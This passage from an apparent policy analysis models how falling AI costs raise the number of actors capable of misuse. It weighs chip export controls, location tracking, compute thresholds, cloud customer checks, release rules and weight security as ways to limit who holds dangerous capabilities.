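Restrictions that last equally long can differ greatly in value, depending on what happens when they end. A restriction might hold N at zero for two years, after which N jumps to where it would have been anyway. An export control could work like this if chips and algorithms kept improving elsewhere while it was in force. Once it ended, buyers would immediately get the newest chips and the best published methods. Alternatively, a restriction might delay the whole path, so that N reaches every later level two years late.

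Suppose N starts at 1,000 and doubles every year for ten years. Without any restriction, exposure is 1,000 × (2¹⁰ − 1)/ln 2, or about 1.48 million actor-years. Only about 4,300 of these fall in the first two years, so a two-year hold cuts the total by 0.3%. A two-year shift cuts it by 75%, because N is a quarter as large in every later year. A lasting one-year shift would cut it by half. This is simple arithmetic, not a finding from any of the papers, but it shows that we can tell little about a restriction's effect from its length alone.

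Many real measures would fall between the two. A developer that waits two years before publishing a dangerous model may delay everyone by two years if nobody else can produce an equivalent, but by six months at most if a rival publishes one after six months. Keeping algorithms secret can delay the fall in costs for as long as outsiders fail to rediscover them. A control on chips alone doesn't slow algorithmic progress, so part of the delay disappears when the control ends.

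A halt to all frontier development may delay later progress by less than the length of the halt, because computing power can keep growing in the meantime and speed up research afterwards. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival powers that agree to pause while their stock of computing power doubles every six months. In his example, the follower begins six months behind. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. After 24 months of pause it would need only 5.7 months, even though the gap in capability has not changed. Gan chose the numbers for illustration, and his subject is a pause at the frontier to avoid losing control of AI, not the spread of a fixed capability. But the mechanism also applies to misuse, so if the inputs to AI accumulate while a restriction is in force, some of the delay will be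 lost when it ends.

Pilz and colleagues also argue that a pause agreed among leading developers can work only while few others are able to continue development. As the pause goes on, the access effect puts the dangerous models within reach of more outsiders, so a long pause would need worldwide coordination and strict oversight of computing power.

### Defences that keep improving

If a one-off improvement in defence buys only one doubling time, the obvious alternative is to keep improving. Suppose that s falls continuously at a rate d, so s = s₀e^(−dt), while N grows at the rate r and the attempt rate a stays constant. The hazard after t years is then

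h(t) = h₀e^((r − d)t),

where h₀ is the starting hazard. If d is greater than r, the hazard shrinks every year and its sum over all future time is h₀/(d − r). If d equals r, the hazard is constant and the sum is infinite. If d is smaller than r, the hazard grows. With these constant rates, total risk therefore stays bounded only if defences improve faster than the number of actors grows.

The starting hazard in the example is ln 2/600, or about 0.12% a year. With N doubling every year, the outcomes are as follows.

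| Yearly fall in s | What happens to the hazard | Chance of catastrophe within ten years | Chance that it ever happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | doubles every year | 82% | 100% |
| 40% | grows 20% a year | 3.2% | 100% |
| 50% | stays constant | 1.1% | 100% |
| 67% | falls by a third a year | 0.28% | 0.28% |

In the last column, catastrophe is certain if defences fail the condition and unlikely if they meet it. The risk over ten years changes more gradually. A defence that improves by 40% a year fails the condition but still reduces the chance of catastrophe in the first decade from 82% to 3.2%. A government planning for the next ten years therefore has good reason to improve defences even if it cannot keep up with the growth in N. The condition matters most to people who care whether civilisation survives for thousands of years.

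Two earlier papers derive the long-run part of this result in other settings. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) asks how anything, from a hard drive's data to a civilisation, could have a chance of lasting forever. A constant yearly risk, however small, makes eventual loss certain. If each year's risk is a fixed fraction b of the year before, the infinite future is only as dangerous as 1/(1 − b) years at the starting risk, or two and a half years for b = 0.6. This is the year-by-year version of 1/(d − r). Eubanks also shows that the risk need not fall exponentially for long-run survival to be possible, but it must keep falling towards zero. Loss is therefore still certain eventually if the defences leave any constant risk untouched, such as that of a giant comet.

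Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reach the same requirement that cumulative risk be finite. In one of their examples, technology increases danger in proportion to (1 + t)^k, while independent safety measures reduce it in proportion to (1 + t)^(−2). Cumulative risk is finite if k is below one and infinite if k is above one. These curves change much more slowly than exponentials, but the outcome again depends on whether protection outpaces danger.

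Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main argument is that if the hazard depends only on how far technology in general has advanced, slowing all technology cannot improve long-run survival, because the world then spends longer at each dangerous level. Stopping altogether would keep the hazard above zero forever. In the notation used here, delaying N and the defences equally only postpones the same total risk. This challenges the case for restriction, although they point out that their result does not cover slowing only some technologies, which is what a restriction on dangerous AI is meant to do.

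In the last row of the table, N doubles each year and s falls by two thirds. If a restriction delays the path of N by two years while defences keep improving at their old pace, total risk falls by a factor of e^(2d), which here is nine. Even a two-year hold removes 56% of the total, compared with 0.3% of ten-year exposure in the earlier case without improving defences. A hold removes only early risk, which is most of the total when the hazard is shrinking but little of it when the hazard is growing. A short restriction is therefore most valuable when defenders are already improving quickly, and close to useless when they are not improving at all.

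It is harder to say whether d could exceed r for long. One reason for hope comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which people become willing to give up more consumption for protection as they grow richer. Under some conditions, the hazard in the model rises and then falls towards zero. That result requires a government that responds sensibly to the danger. Incomes also grow by only a few per cent a year, so the mechanism looks far too slow to keep up with a number of actors that doubles annually.

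Sotos argues that if life is vulnerable to a million different biological attacks and each defence takes a year to develop, people could be exposed for a million years, however well each defence works. Because an attacker needs only one open method, closing them one by one barely lowers s until almost all are closed. A steady fall in s therefore requires defences that work against many attacks at once. These defences must also be in use, since a vaccine that exists only in a laboratory does not change s.

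Improvements in attackers' capabilities also lower d. The performance effect gives everyone better models over time, and those may help people carry out a given attack more reliably. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) asks whether AI help with planning terrorist attacks leads to more attempts, by enabling more people, or to a higher success rate, by improving execution. If it raises the success rate, d has to be the net rate after subtracting the attackers' gains, so a government could spend heavily on defence and still have a d of zero.

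### When everyone who could have it has it

N has a ceiling, N_max, because only so many people have the means to attempt an attack. Once all of them have the capability, further falls in cost leave N unchanged, and the hazard settles at N_max × a × s. After that, only a lower attempt rate (a) or a lower success probability (s) reduces the hazard, unless a government can take the capability away from people who already have it.

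Suppose the number of actors starts at 1,000, doubles yearly for ten years and then stays at about 1.02 million. Each actor has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of attempting and succeeding, far lower than in the earlier example. Over a century, exposure is 93.6 million actor-years, of which the ten years of growth contribute only 1.5 million, and the chance of catastrophe is 8.9%. Delaying the whole path by two years, which reduced exposure over the first decade by 75%, reduces it over the century by only about 2%, because the delay removes just two of the many years at the peak number of actors. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 8.8% with that delay, and to 4.6% if s were halved throughout the century.

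Saturation also relaxes the demanding condition on defences, because they have to outpace the growth in N only while N is growing. Fast growth ends soon: going from 1,000 actors to a million takes three years at a tenfold increase per year, compared with nearly seven centuries at 1% a year. After the ceiling, any steady fall in s, even 1% a year, keeps the total finite. But if the growth phase is dangerous enough, civilisation may not reach the ceiling. In the earlier example, with a chance of about 1.2 in a million per actor, the median came before N had reached half a million.

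The ceiling on N is uncertain. It could be nearly everyone with a laptop if AI can supply all the missing skill, or only a few thousand people if an attack still requires expert hands and a laboratory. In the second case, cheap AI matters less and restricting AI would never have helped much, but controlling laboratory materials could still lower s for everyone. Pilz and colleagues describe a separate ceiling on performance, where a better model no longer helps with the task. This ceiling does not limit N, but it allows small actors to catch up with the leaders, who then lose any defensive advantage their better models gave them.

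### Which measure each case favours

A slow decline in cost favours restriction, at least where few actors start with the capability. With growth of 1% a year, halving N gains about seven decades, and the list of people to watch hardly changes from year to year. Halving s gains just as much time, so the choice depends on which is cheaper, and watching a few organisations often costs less than protecting every possible target. Nuclear weapons are close to this case. The result assumes that nobody publishes or steals the capability, since a single leak could raise N from a handful to thousands overnight.

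A fast decline in costs makes one-off measures nearly worthless, whether they restrict access or harden targets, and favours measures that can change the rates. Restriction can do that if it slows the spread itself, but only for as long as the slower spread lasts, and the work grows with the number of potential actors. If that number doubles every year, officials have about a thousand times as many people to check after ten years. A repaired software flaw or a protected water supply works against the newcomers without anyone having to identify them. The product N × a × s doesn't show this advantage of hardening because it has no term for the work of enforcement. The advantage assumes that attackers do not find ways round the defences as quickly as defenders improve them, and that a and the mix of actors stay roughly the same as access spreads. If the early holders are careful companies and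 the later ones include people who want to cause harm, the hazard grows faster than N and the defences have more attacks to stop.

The case for hardening, and for deterrence and anything else that lowers a, is clearest at saturation. Delaying the ceiling reduces risk only for as long as the delay lasts, whereas lowering s reduces it in every year afterwards. This conclusion holds only if the capability has become too cheap and widespread to control and defences are possible. If an attack has no workable defence, s stays where it is, and the only way left to reduce that risk is to prevent or postpone access, even if that requires the intrusive controls in Toner's example. The conclusion does not extend to policies aimed at the frontier, where the number of leading developers can stay small while costs fall. Toner excludes those policies and the risk of an AI takeover from her argument.

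## How fast the cost of a dangerous capability falls

Someone who wants an AI system with a particular dangerous ability can train one, adapt an open-weight model that somebody else has published, pay a company for access, or steal a model's parameters. Whether that person becomes a capable actor depends on the cheapest of these routes:

cost = min(training, adapting, buying access, stealing),

where each figure includes running the model for as long as the attempt takes.

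These costs change at different rates and for different reasons. Training gets cheaper fairly steadily. Adapting an open-weight model is impossible until someone publishes a good enough one, and may then cost very little. Access gets cheaper as companies compete, but a customer with bad intentions also has to get past identity checks and refusals. The cost of theft depends on how well developers guard their models, and better training methods don't reduce it.

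Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the same choice with waiting times instead of prices. Each route opens at random, at a constant average rate, and the actor uses whichever opens first. If the routes are independent, their rates add up, so the average wait is 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …). For illustration, if theft succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year, copying through a paid account at 0.3 and a rival's public release at 0.5, the average wait is one year. Making theft impossible would lengthen it only to 15 months. Commey also treats the wait as specific to a task. A model may be able to find software flaws but not carry out a break-in by itself, so its release can end the wait for only the first capability.

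### Training a model from scratch

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how much less computation a given level of ability requires each year. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, often become too easy within a year or two, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, C. They then assumed that

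C = k·log F + b,

where F is the computation used in training, k is how strongly ability rises with it, and b is the quality of the training methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same C falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, give a sixfold fall per year.

The weak point is k, because estimating it requires models that differ in computation but share methods and data. Only three families had enough such models, all of them generations of Meta's LLaMA. Taken separately, the three families give falls of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold. Including statistical error, the range is from no fall to 50-fold. An earlier study, published in 2024 by Ho and other colleagues, estimated a rate of about threefold, using data on initial training from 2012 to 2023.

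The sixfold figure describes how fast the leaders' methods improve. For a fixed capability, it matters more how fast latecomers can reach a level that someone else has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures this. For each of several levels of ability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less training computation than any earlier model. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year in an average that weights the levels by the author's judgement. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

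A reader objected in the comments that these numbers are too high, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks and trained them to reason at length before answering. The author replied that progress consists of adopting better methods, but agreed that the comparison may be unfair if reasoning models save computation in training by using more when they answer. An attacker who trains a model needs computation both to train it and to run it.

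The source of the progress also affects who benefits. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of it may come from better training data. Anyone can use a published algorithm, but a carefully prepared dataset stays with the company that made it unless the company shares it. The paper also argues that changing some statistical assumptions could shift existing estimates of the progress by nearly a factor of ten.

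Cheaper hardware adds to these savings. Pilz and colleagues report that the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled about every two years, or grown about 1.4-fold a year. The table combines that rate with different estimates of training efficiency for a model that costs $100 million to train today.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until training costs $1 million | Time until it costs $10,000 |
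|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.2 years | 6.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |
| 20-fold | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 60-fold | 1.0 year | 2.1 years |

Even at the fastest rate, training would stay too expensive for most individuals for about two years. The true wait would be longer, since the estimates cover only the final training run, not staff, data or failed experiments. The starting price is also rising. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch AI has found that the cost of training the leading language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A capability that first appears a year later therefore starts out about 3.5 times as expensive and, at the sixfold rate, takes about seven months longer to fall to any given price.

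An individual attacker will therefore rarely train the model. Cheaper training matters mainly because it lets more companies publish one. If each of five companies independently has a 10% chance per year of publishing a model with the dangerous capability, the chance that none does in a given year is 59%. With 15 companies, it is 21%.

### The price of use

Companies usually charge for access to a model by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. In 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the price per token for a fixed level of benchmark performance was falling by a median factor of 50 a year. The factor ranged from 9 to 900 depending on the performance level.

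Price per token can mislead because newer models often reason at length and use many more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. They focused on models from April 2024 to November 2025 that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. At a fixed score, the cost fell about fivefold a year on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, and about twelvefold a year on competition mathematics. The central estimate for software engineering was also about fivefold a year, but it rests on 13 data points, which are consistent with no fall.

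Part of this fall in cost comes from competition between sellers. Open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer, have thinner profit margins, and their cost fell a little under fivefold on both the science and the mathematics tests. After allowing for cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine benefits from better algorithms and chips but not from competition between sellers.

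*The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report by Roodman and Emberson (2026), tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the same rate for the past five years, but Epoch AI extrapolated the values before 2023, as Tom's Hardware notes in *The price of AI is crashing*.

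Costs fall much faster for new capabilities than for older ones. The cost of reaching a given score falls about 66% a quarter when a model has just set it as a record, and 32% a quarter after two years, according to Hindustan Times's report on the study. Over a year, these rates compound to falls of about 75-fold and nearly fivefold. Emberson and Roodman suggest that sellers can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors offer it too. A dangerous capability may therefore get cheaper fastest in its first year or two, when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

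Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. His index averages list prices across the whole market, but this does not fully explain the difference, because even the lowest price among models above the market's median capability in January 2025 fell only 37% a year. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task. This does not refute Emberson and Roodman, because his task data include only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest for their performance in Emberson and Roodman's data.

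An attacker's cost is the cost of completing the whole job with the cheapest model that can do it. The studies of benchmark cost, which found falls of roughly five- to 13-fold a year, are therefore a better guide to that cost than Zhu's index of list prices per token. Zhu's index does show how uneven the decline can be. Half of its total fall came in two months of 2025, when cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and it did not fall at all from January to July 2026. Prices could therefore stay flat for half a year and then drop sharply.

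### How long open-weight models take to catch up

A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody can do this once a person is running a downloaded model. Attackers therefore have reason to care about the release lag, the time between the first closed model reaching a level of ability and the first open-weight model matching it. In 2024, Epoch AI put this lag at about a year. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI put it at four months. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks and warned against drawing wider conclusions from that figure.

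If the price of using a model falls 13-fold a year, it falls by a little more than half during a four-month lag before an open-weight release. The release itself matters far more to an attacker, who no longer has to get past monitoring or refusals. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears, because the leading companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of ability. This is a good argument about competition for ordinary customers, but someone planning an attack may be willing to pay extra for a model that no company monitors.

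The best open-weight models can still require expensive chips, which most users would have to rent. Smaller models that don't need those chips later catch up. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the delay between the frontier and models that run on a consumer graphics card at a year or less. Once a capable model runs on such a card, a user needs neither an account with an AI company nor rented computing power, so no supplier can notice what the user is doing. The figure is from 2025, and a small model may match a large one's benchmark score without matching its other abilities.

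One way for followers to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The follower gets some of the leader's ability without repeating all the computation that produced it. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the computation in the final training run doesn't include what was used to train the original model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation may be one reason costs fall faster for more capable models, at 31-fold a year for the highest band of science scores compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. Neither paper measures how much of the catching up is due to distillation.

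Unlike independent research, distillation requires an existing model to copy. Outsiders can't distill a model that its developer keeps entirely private unless they steal it first. A developer that sells access has to spot customers who are collecting answers to train a rival model.

### Why capable actors multiply at a different rate

None of these figures measures how fast N, the number of capable actors, grows. One reason is that benchmarks can make followers look closer than they are. Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks behind his capability scale and found that six behaved differently for older and newer models, a pattern consistent with test questions leaking into training data. Dropping the six barely changed the ranking of the models, but under one method it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 59% to 32%. The tests therefore rank models more reliably than they measure the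 gaps between them. If developers of open-weight models tune them to the tests more heavily than their closed competitors do, open-weight models will reach a given score before they have the ability it is supposed to measure, and the true lag will be longer than four months.

A cheap answer to an exam question also does not imply a cheap attack, because an attack may require an AI agent, a model that carries out many steps by itself, to work for hours or days. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that the well-known charts of agents completing ever longer tasks leave out the cost of the work. Over the seven years they cover, the number of tokens per task grew about 100,000-fold. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord, agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, so making the model smarter does not remove the cost. Gundlach and colleagues likewise find that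 the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose three- to 18-fold each year, even while the cost of reaching any fixed score fell.

These costs are still small compared with wages. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that the cost per task has risen with the length of the task. But at the length where models succeed half the time, a model still costs only about 3% as much as a human. At that ratio, a model could attempt a job that would take $10,000 of skilled labour for about $300. Running costs may keep the poorest attackers from using the newest capabilities for a while, but they are unlikely to stop a criminal group that could have afforded to hire people.

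The need for materials and skills can limit the growth of N, the number of people who can afford an attack, much more tightly. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $20,000 for AI. If the AI became free, the attack would still cost $80,000. If budgets follow a power law with exponent α = 1, as in the earlier calculation, N would rise by at most 25%. In general, if AI is a share w of the total cost, free AI multiplies N by at most (1/(1 − w))^α. With w = 90% and α = 1, that limit is tenfold. The limit no longer applies if AI also replaces the other inputs, though laboratory skill may be hard to replace.

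N could therefore grow at very different rates. When AI is nearly the whole cost of an attempt, as it may be for some cyberattacks, a 5- to 13-fold yearly fall in cost would multiply N by 4 to 28 each year, using the exponents of 0.89 to 1.3 that fit company sizes and business owners' wealth. N would then double every two and a half to six months. Under Zhu's slower decline, N would grow 1.6- to 2-fold a year. Faster growth is more plausible soon after a capability appears, and slower growth after a couple of years, when its price is falling more slowly. A single open-weight release could make N grow faster than any of these rates. When materials or hands-on skill make up most of the cost and AI cannot replace them, N may hardly grow, however cheap the models become.

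## Limiting holders through chips, customer checks and release rules

A government that wants few actors to have dangerous AI has to address every way of getting it. Chip controls make training harder, customer checks cover paid access and rented computing power, release rules limit which models are published for others to adapt, and security measures protect against theft. An attacker will use the cheapest route still open, so closing one route raises the cost of an attempt only to that of the next cheapest. If paid access cost $1,000 and running a downloaded model cost $3,000, even a perfect identity check would add only $2,000 to the cost of an attempt.

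*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for controls on all of these routes. Its strategy has three parts. Under deterrence, rival powers threaten to sabotage each other's attempts to dominate the world through AI. Nonproliferation keeps dangerous AI away from terrorists and small rogue states. Competitiveness means building up a country's own chip supply, economy and armed forces. Only nonproliferation is restriction in the sense used here. Hendrycks and colleagues think threats can restrain superpowers, but that rogue actors are too unpredictable to deter, so governments must limit what they can do. They also expect rivals to cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear arms, because neither side gains when such weapons reach terrorists.

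### Export controls and chip tracking

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check the records against the chips in data centres and verify that owners had scrapped obsolete chips rather than resold them. Chips suit this treatment because they are physical objects that few companies can make, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm.

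They expect chip controls to hold back rogue actors because training computation and benchmark performance have a correlation of over 95% across models. This is good evidence that whoever has more computing power can train a better model, but it does not show that a particular ability will always need the same amount of computation. The estimates in the previous section suggest that the amount falls severalfold each year. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but nobody has found a comparable minimum for the computation needed to produce a dangerous ability.

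Current US export controls have a different aim from those Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has used the US controls mainly to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for leading AI models. The controls can slow an organisation that needs tens of thousands of chips, but they do not apply to a criminal in the United States who needs a few. They could still affect that criminal indirectly by preventing a company from training a model it would otherwise have published.

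The controls have also changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. That May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew most of it, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported in January 2026 that the administration had decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25% payment to the US government. By early December Nvidia had stopped those sales, and Congress was close to banning exports of the next generation of chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

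If the computation needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year, it falls about 15-fold in 18 months. That probably exceeds the improvement from one generation of chips to the next. The ban could still keep Chinese companies behind American ones, which would have better chips and also benefit from better algorithms. It is much less likely to keep Chinese companies from reaching a capability that American companies already had when the ban began.

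Smugglers get round the controls by sending chips through third countries. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. A US senator's office cited reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The share of chips stopped is a poor measure of how much the controls reduce misuse, because one model trained on smuggled chips and then published is available to everyone.

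Location tracking would make chip smuggling easier to notice. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that timing signals from several known places can locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country it is in. A chip could shut itself down if it failed the test or if someone had tampered with it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect perfect security, since a skilled team might copy a chip's digital identity and send the replies from somewhere else.

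As of early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland notes that an industry group including Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since announced that foreign companies renting out its chips must install software that can report where the chips are. But a government can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it, and tracking only the most advanced chips matters less as older ones become good enough for the same task.

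### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws use the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of danger. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10²⁶. These laws don't ban models above the thresholds, but they give developers duties such as assessing risks and reporting incidents. A government that wanted to limit the number of holders could require a licence for models above a similar threshold.

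Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability X takes 10²⁶ operations today, and a regulator sets the threshold there. Suppose also that better methods later make training ten times as efficient.

| | At first | After a tenfold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Computation needed for X | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Does the threshold cover the cheapest model with X? | Yes | No, the model is ten times too small |
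| Ability of a model right at the threshold | X | What would have taken 10²⁷ operations at first |

The threshold still covers developers near the frontier, but anyone willing to train a model a tenth as large can now get the capability it was meant to control. A tenfold efficiency gain takes about two years if efficiency triples each year, 15 months if it rises sixfold a year, and ten months if it rises 16-fold a year, the median estimate for developers catching up to a capability level already reached.

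The regulator could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ to cover X again. If developers' budgets follow a power law with an exponent near one, as company sizes roughly do, about ten times as many developers would then need a licence. Lowering the threshold again after the next tenfold gain would multiply their number by another ten. Even a well-chosen threshold could miss someone who adapts a published model, because adapting it may take only a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it.

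Defining the threshold by tested ability would stop this drift, but the regulator would then have to find every model worth testing. One advantage of counting operations is that large training runs are hard to hide. Pilz and colleagues therefore value overseeing the largest computing clusters mainly as a way to find new dangers where they first appear.

### Checks on cloud customers

A company that cannot import chips can rent them in another country's data centre. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that its export rules did not cover such a service because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has supplied Chinese customers with computing power from chips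 in Southeast Asia.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalising it. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, has passed the House of Representatives.

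In November 2026 the department issued a rule of its own. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced US chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give significant computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with its numerical precision. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, and includes access through intermediaries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that exporters also need a licence if someone will use the remote access to train or supply models for the restricted companies.

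The rule relies on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns it. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before sending the chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule is already in force, but its legal basis may be open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that the department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to regulate such services.

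An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If developers achieve 40% of that in practice, 750 H100s perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. Training a model that takes 10²⁶ operations would then take nearly 11 years, which is a real obstacle. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, reaching the same capability would take about 13 months, and if they became 100 times more efficient, it would take under six weeks. Better algorithms therefore loosen the limit, but better chips don't, because the limit is set in processing power rather than number of chips. A customer could also get around the limit by splitting its rentals among unconnected providers and accepting slower training.

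These checks are based on ownership and scale, so they can stop a Chinese AI company from renting a large cluster, but not a terrorist group in a permitted country from renting one chip to run a model it has downloaded. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large cloud providers could also monitor for suspicious activity and shut down models that are causing harm. This could work while a few providers own most AI chips, but it would not stop someone from running a model on a suitable computer at home.

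### Checks on users of a model

An AI company can check the people who use its model, as well as those who rent its computers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest strong safeguards for new anonymous accounts, while a virologist who studies pathogens could get fuller access after proving who they are and why they need it. If a user tries to get around the safeguards, the company can close the account, and the user would have to pass another identity check to try again. Screening reduces N, and the threat of losing access can reduce the attempt rate among those who get through.

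People can get past such checks with a stolen identity, a front company or a job at an approved institution. The checks are therefore better at stopping novices than trained people with bad intentions. Righetti estimates that each biologist poses far more risk than each untrained person, yet a biology doctorate is the kind of evidence a company would accept. Even so, the checks would prevent most of the extra risk from AI in his main scenario, because that risk comes mostly from science graduates in other fields.

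Identity checks were part of the restricted releases of 2026, which the section on cyberattack covers. They are useful only while the company's model can do something that an unmonitored model cannot. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind, so a determined person may soon be able to get the same ability without an account.

### Release rules

In a staged release, the developer first gives a model to a small group of testers and then to larger groups, stopping if the testers find dangerous uses. The model usually stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests, keep records and withdraw access. If the developer publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), it permanently loses all these controls.

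A release rule reduces N only if it covers nearly everyone who can train the model. In the previous section's example, 15 companies each had a 10% chance per year of publishing a model with a dangerous capability, so the chance that at least one would publish such a model within a year was 79%. If 12 of them signed a binding agreement not to, the chance would fall to 27%. If cheaper training then brought in 15 more companies that had not signed, the chance would rise to 85%, higher than before the agreement.

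Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists, with the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. The US government has instead loosened its controls on model weights. In November 2026 it withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which removed the export category the rule had created for some model weights.

Developers can also keep their training methods secret. Pilz and colleagues observe that OpenAI published details of the data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none about GPT-4 in 2023. Employees who change companies still take some of that knowledge with them.

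A developer that wants to publish a model can first try to make it safer by filtering its training data. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, give the example of Stable Diffusion, an openly published image generator. Users of early versions could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. For version 2.0, the developer removed sexual and other unsuitable images from the training data so that the model would be worse at producing them. A developer could likewise leave papers on dangerous pathogens out of a language model's training data.

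Removing a model's safeguards does not restore knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. A user has to supply that knowledge by training the model further or giving it the missing documents. This is a serious obstacle for novices, who may not know which documents matter, but a small one for experts, who need the model's help less. Filtering may therefore work best against the people who would gain most from the AI. But one skilled person could retrain the model and publish it for everyone else to use. Filtering also removes useful knowledge, since vaccine researchers need many of the same facts about how viruses spread.

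### Security of model weights

A developer that withholds its weights also has to prevent anyone from stealing them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that companies give access to the weights only to employees who need it and vet staff more thoroughly, and that governments warn companies about hacking methods and suspicious people. The aim is to prevent theft by terrorist groups and by employees who believe everyone should have the technology.

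They don't think it is realistic to keep out the most capable states. Keeping them out could take years and drive away much of the workforce, because Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. They regard theft by a rival superpower as less dangerous than public release of the same weights. In the hazard sum, a state that steals the weights adds only one actor to N if it keeps them secret, while a public leak could add millions. But the danger also depends on the state's motives and accident record.

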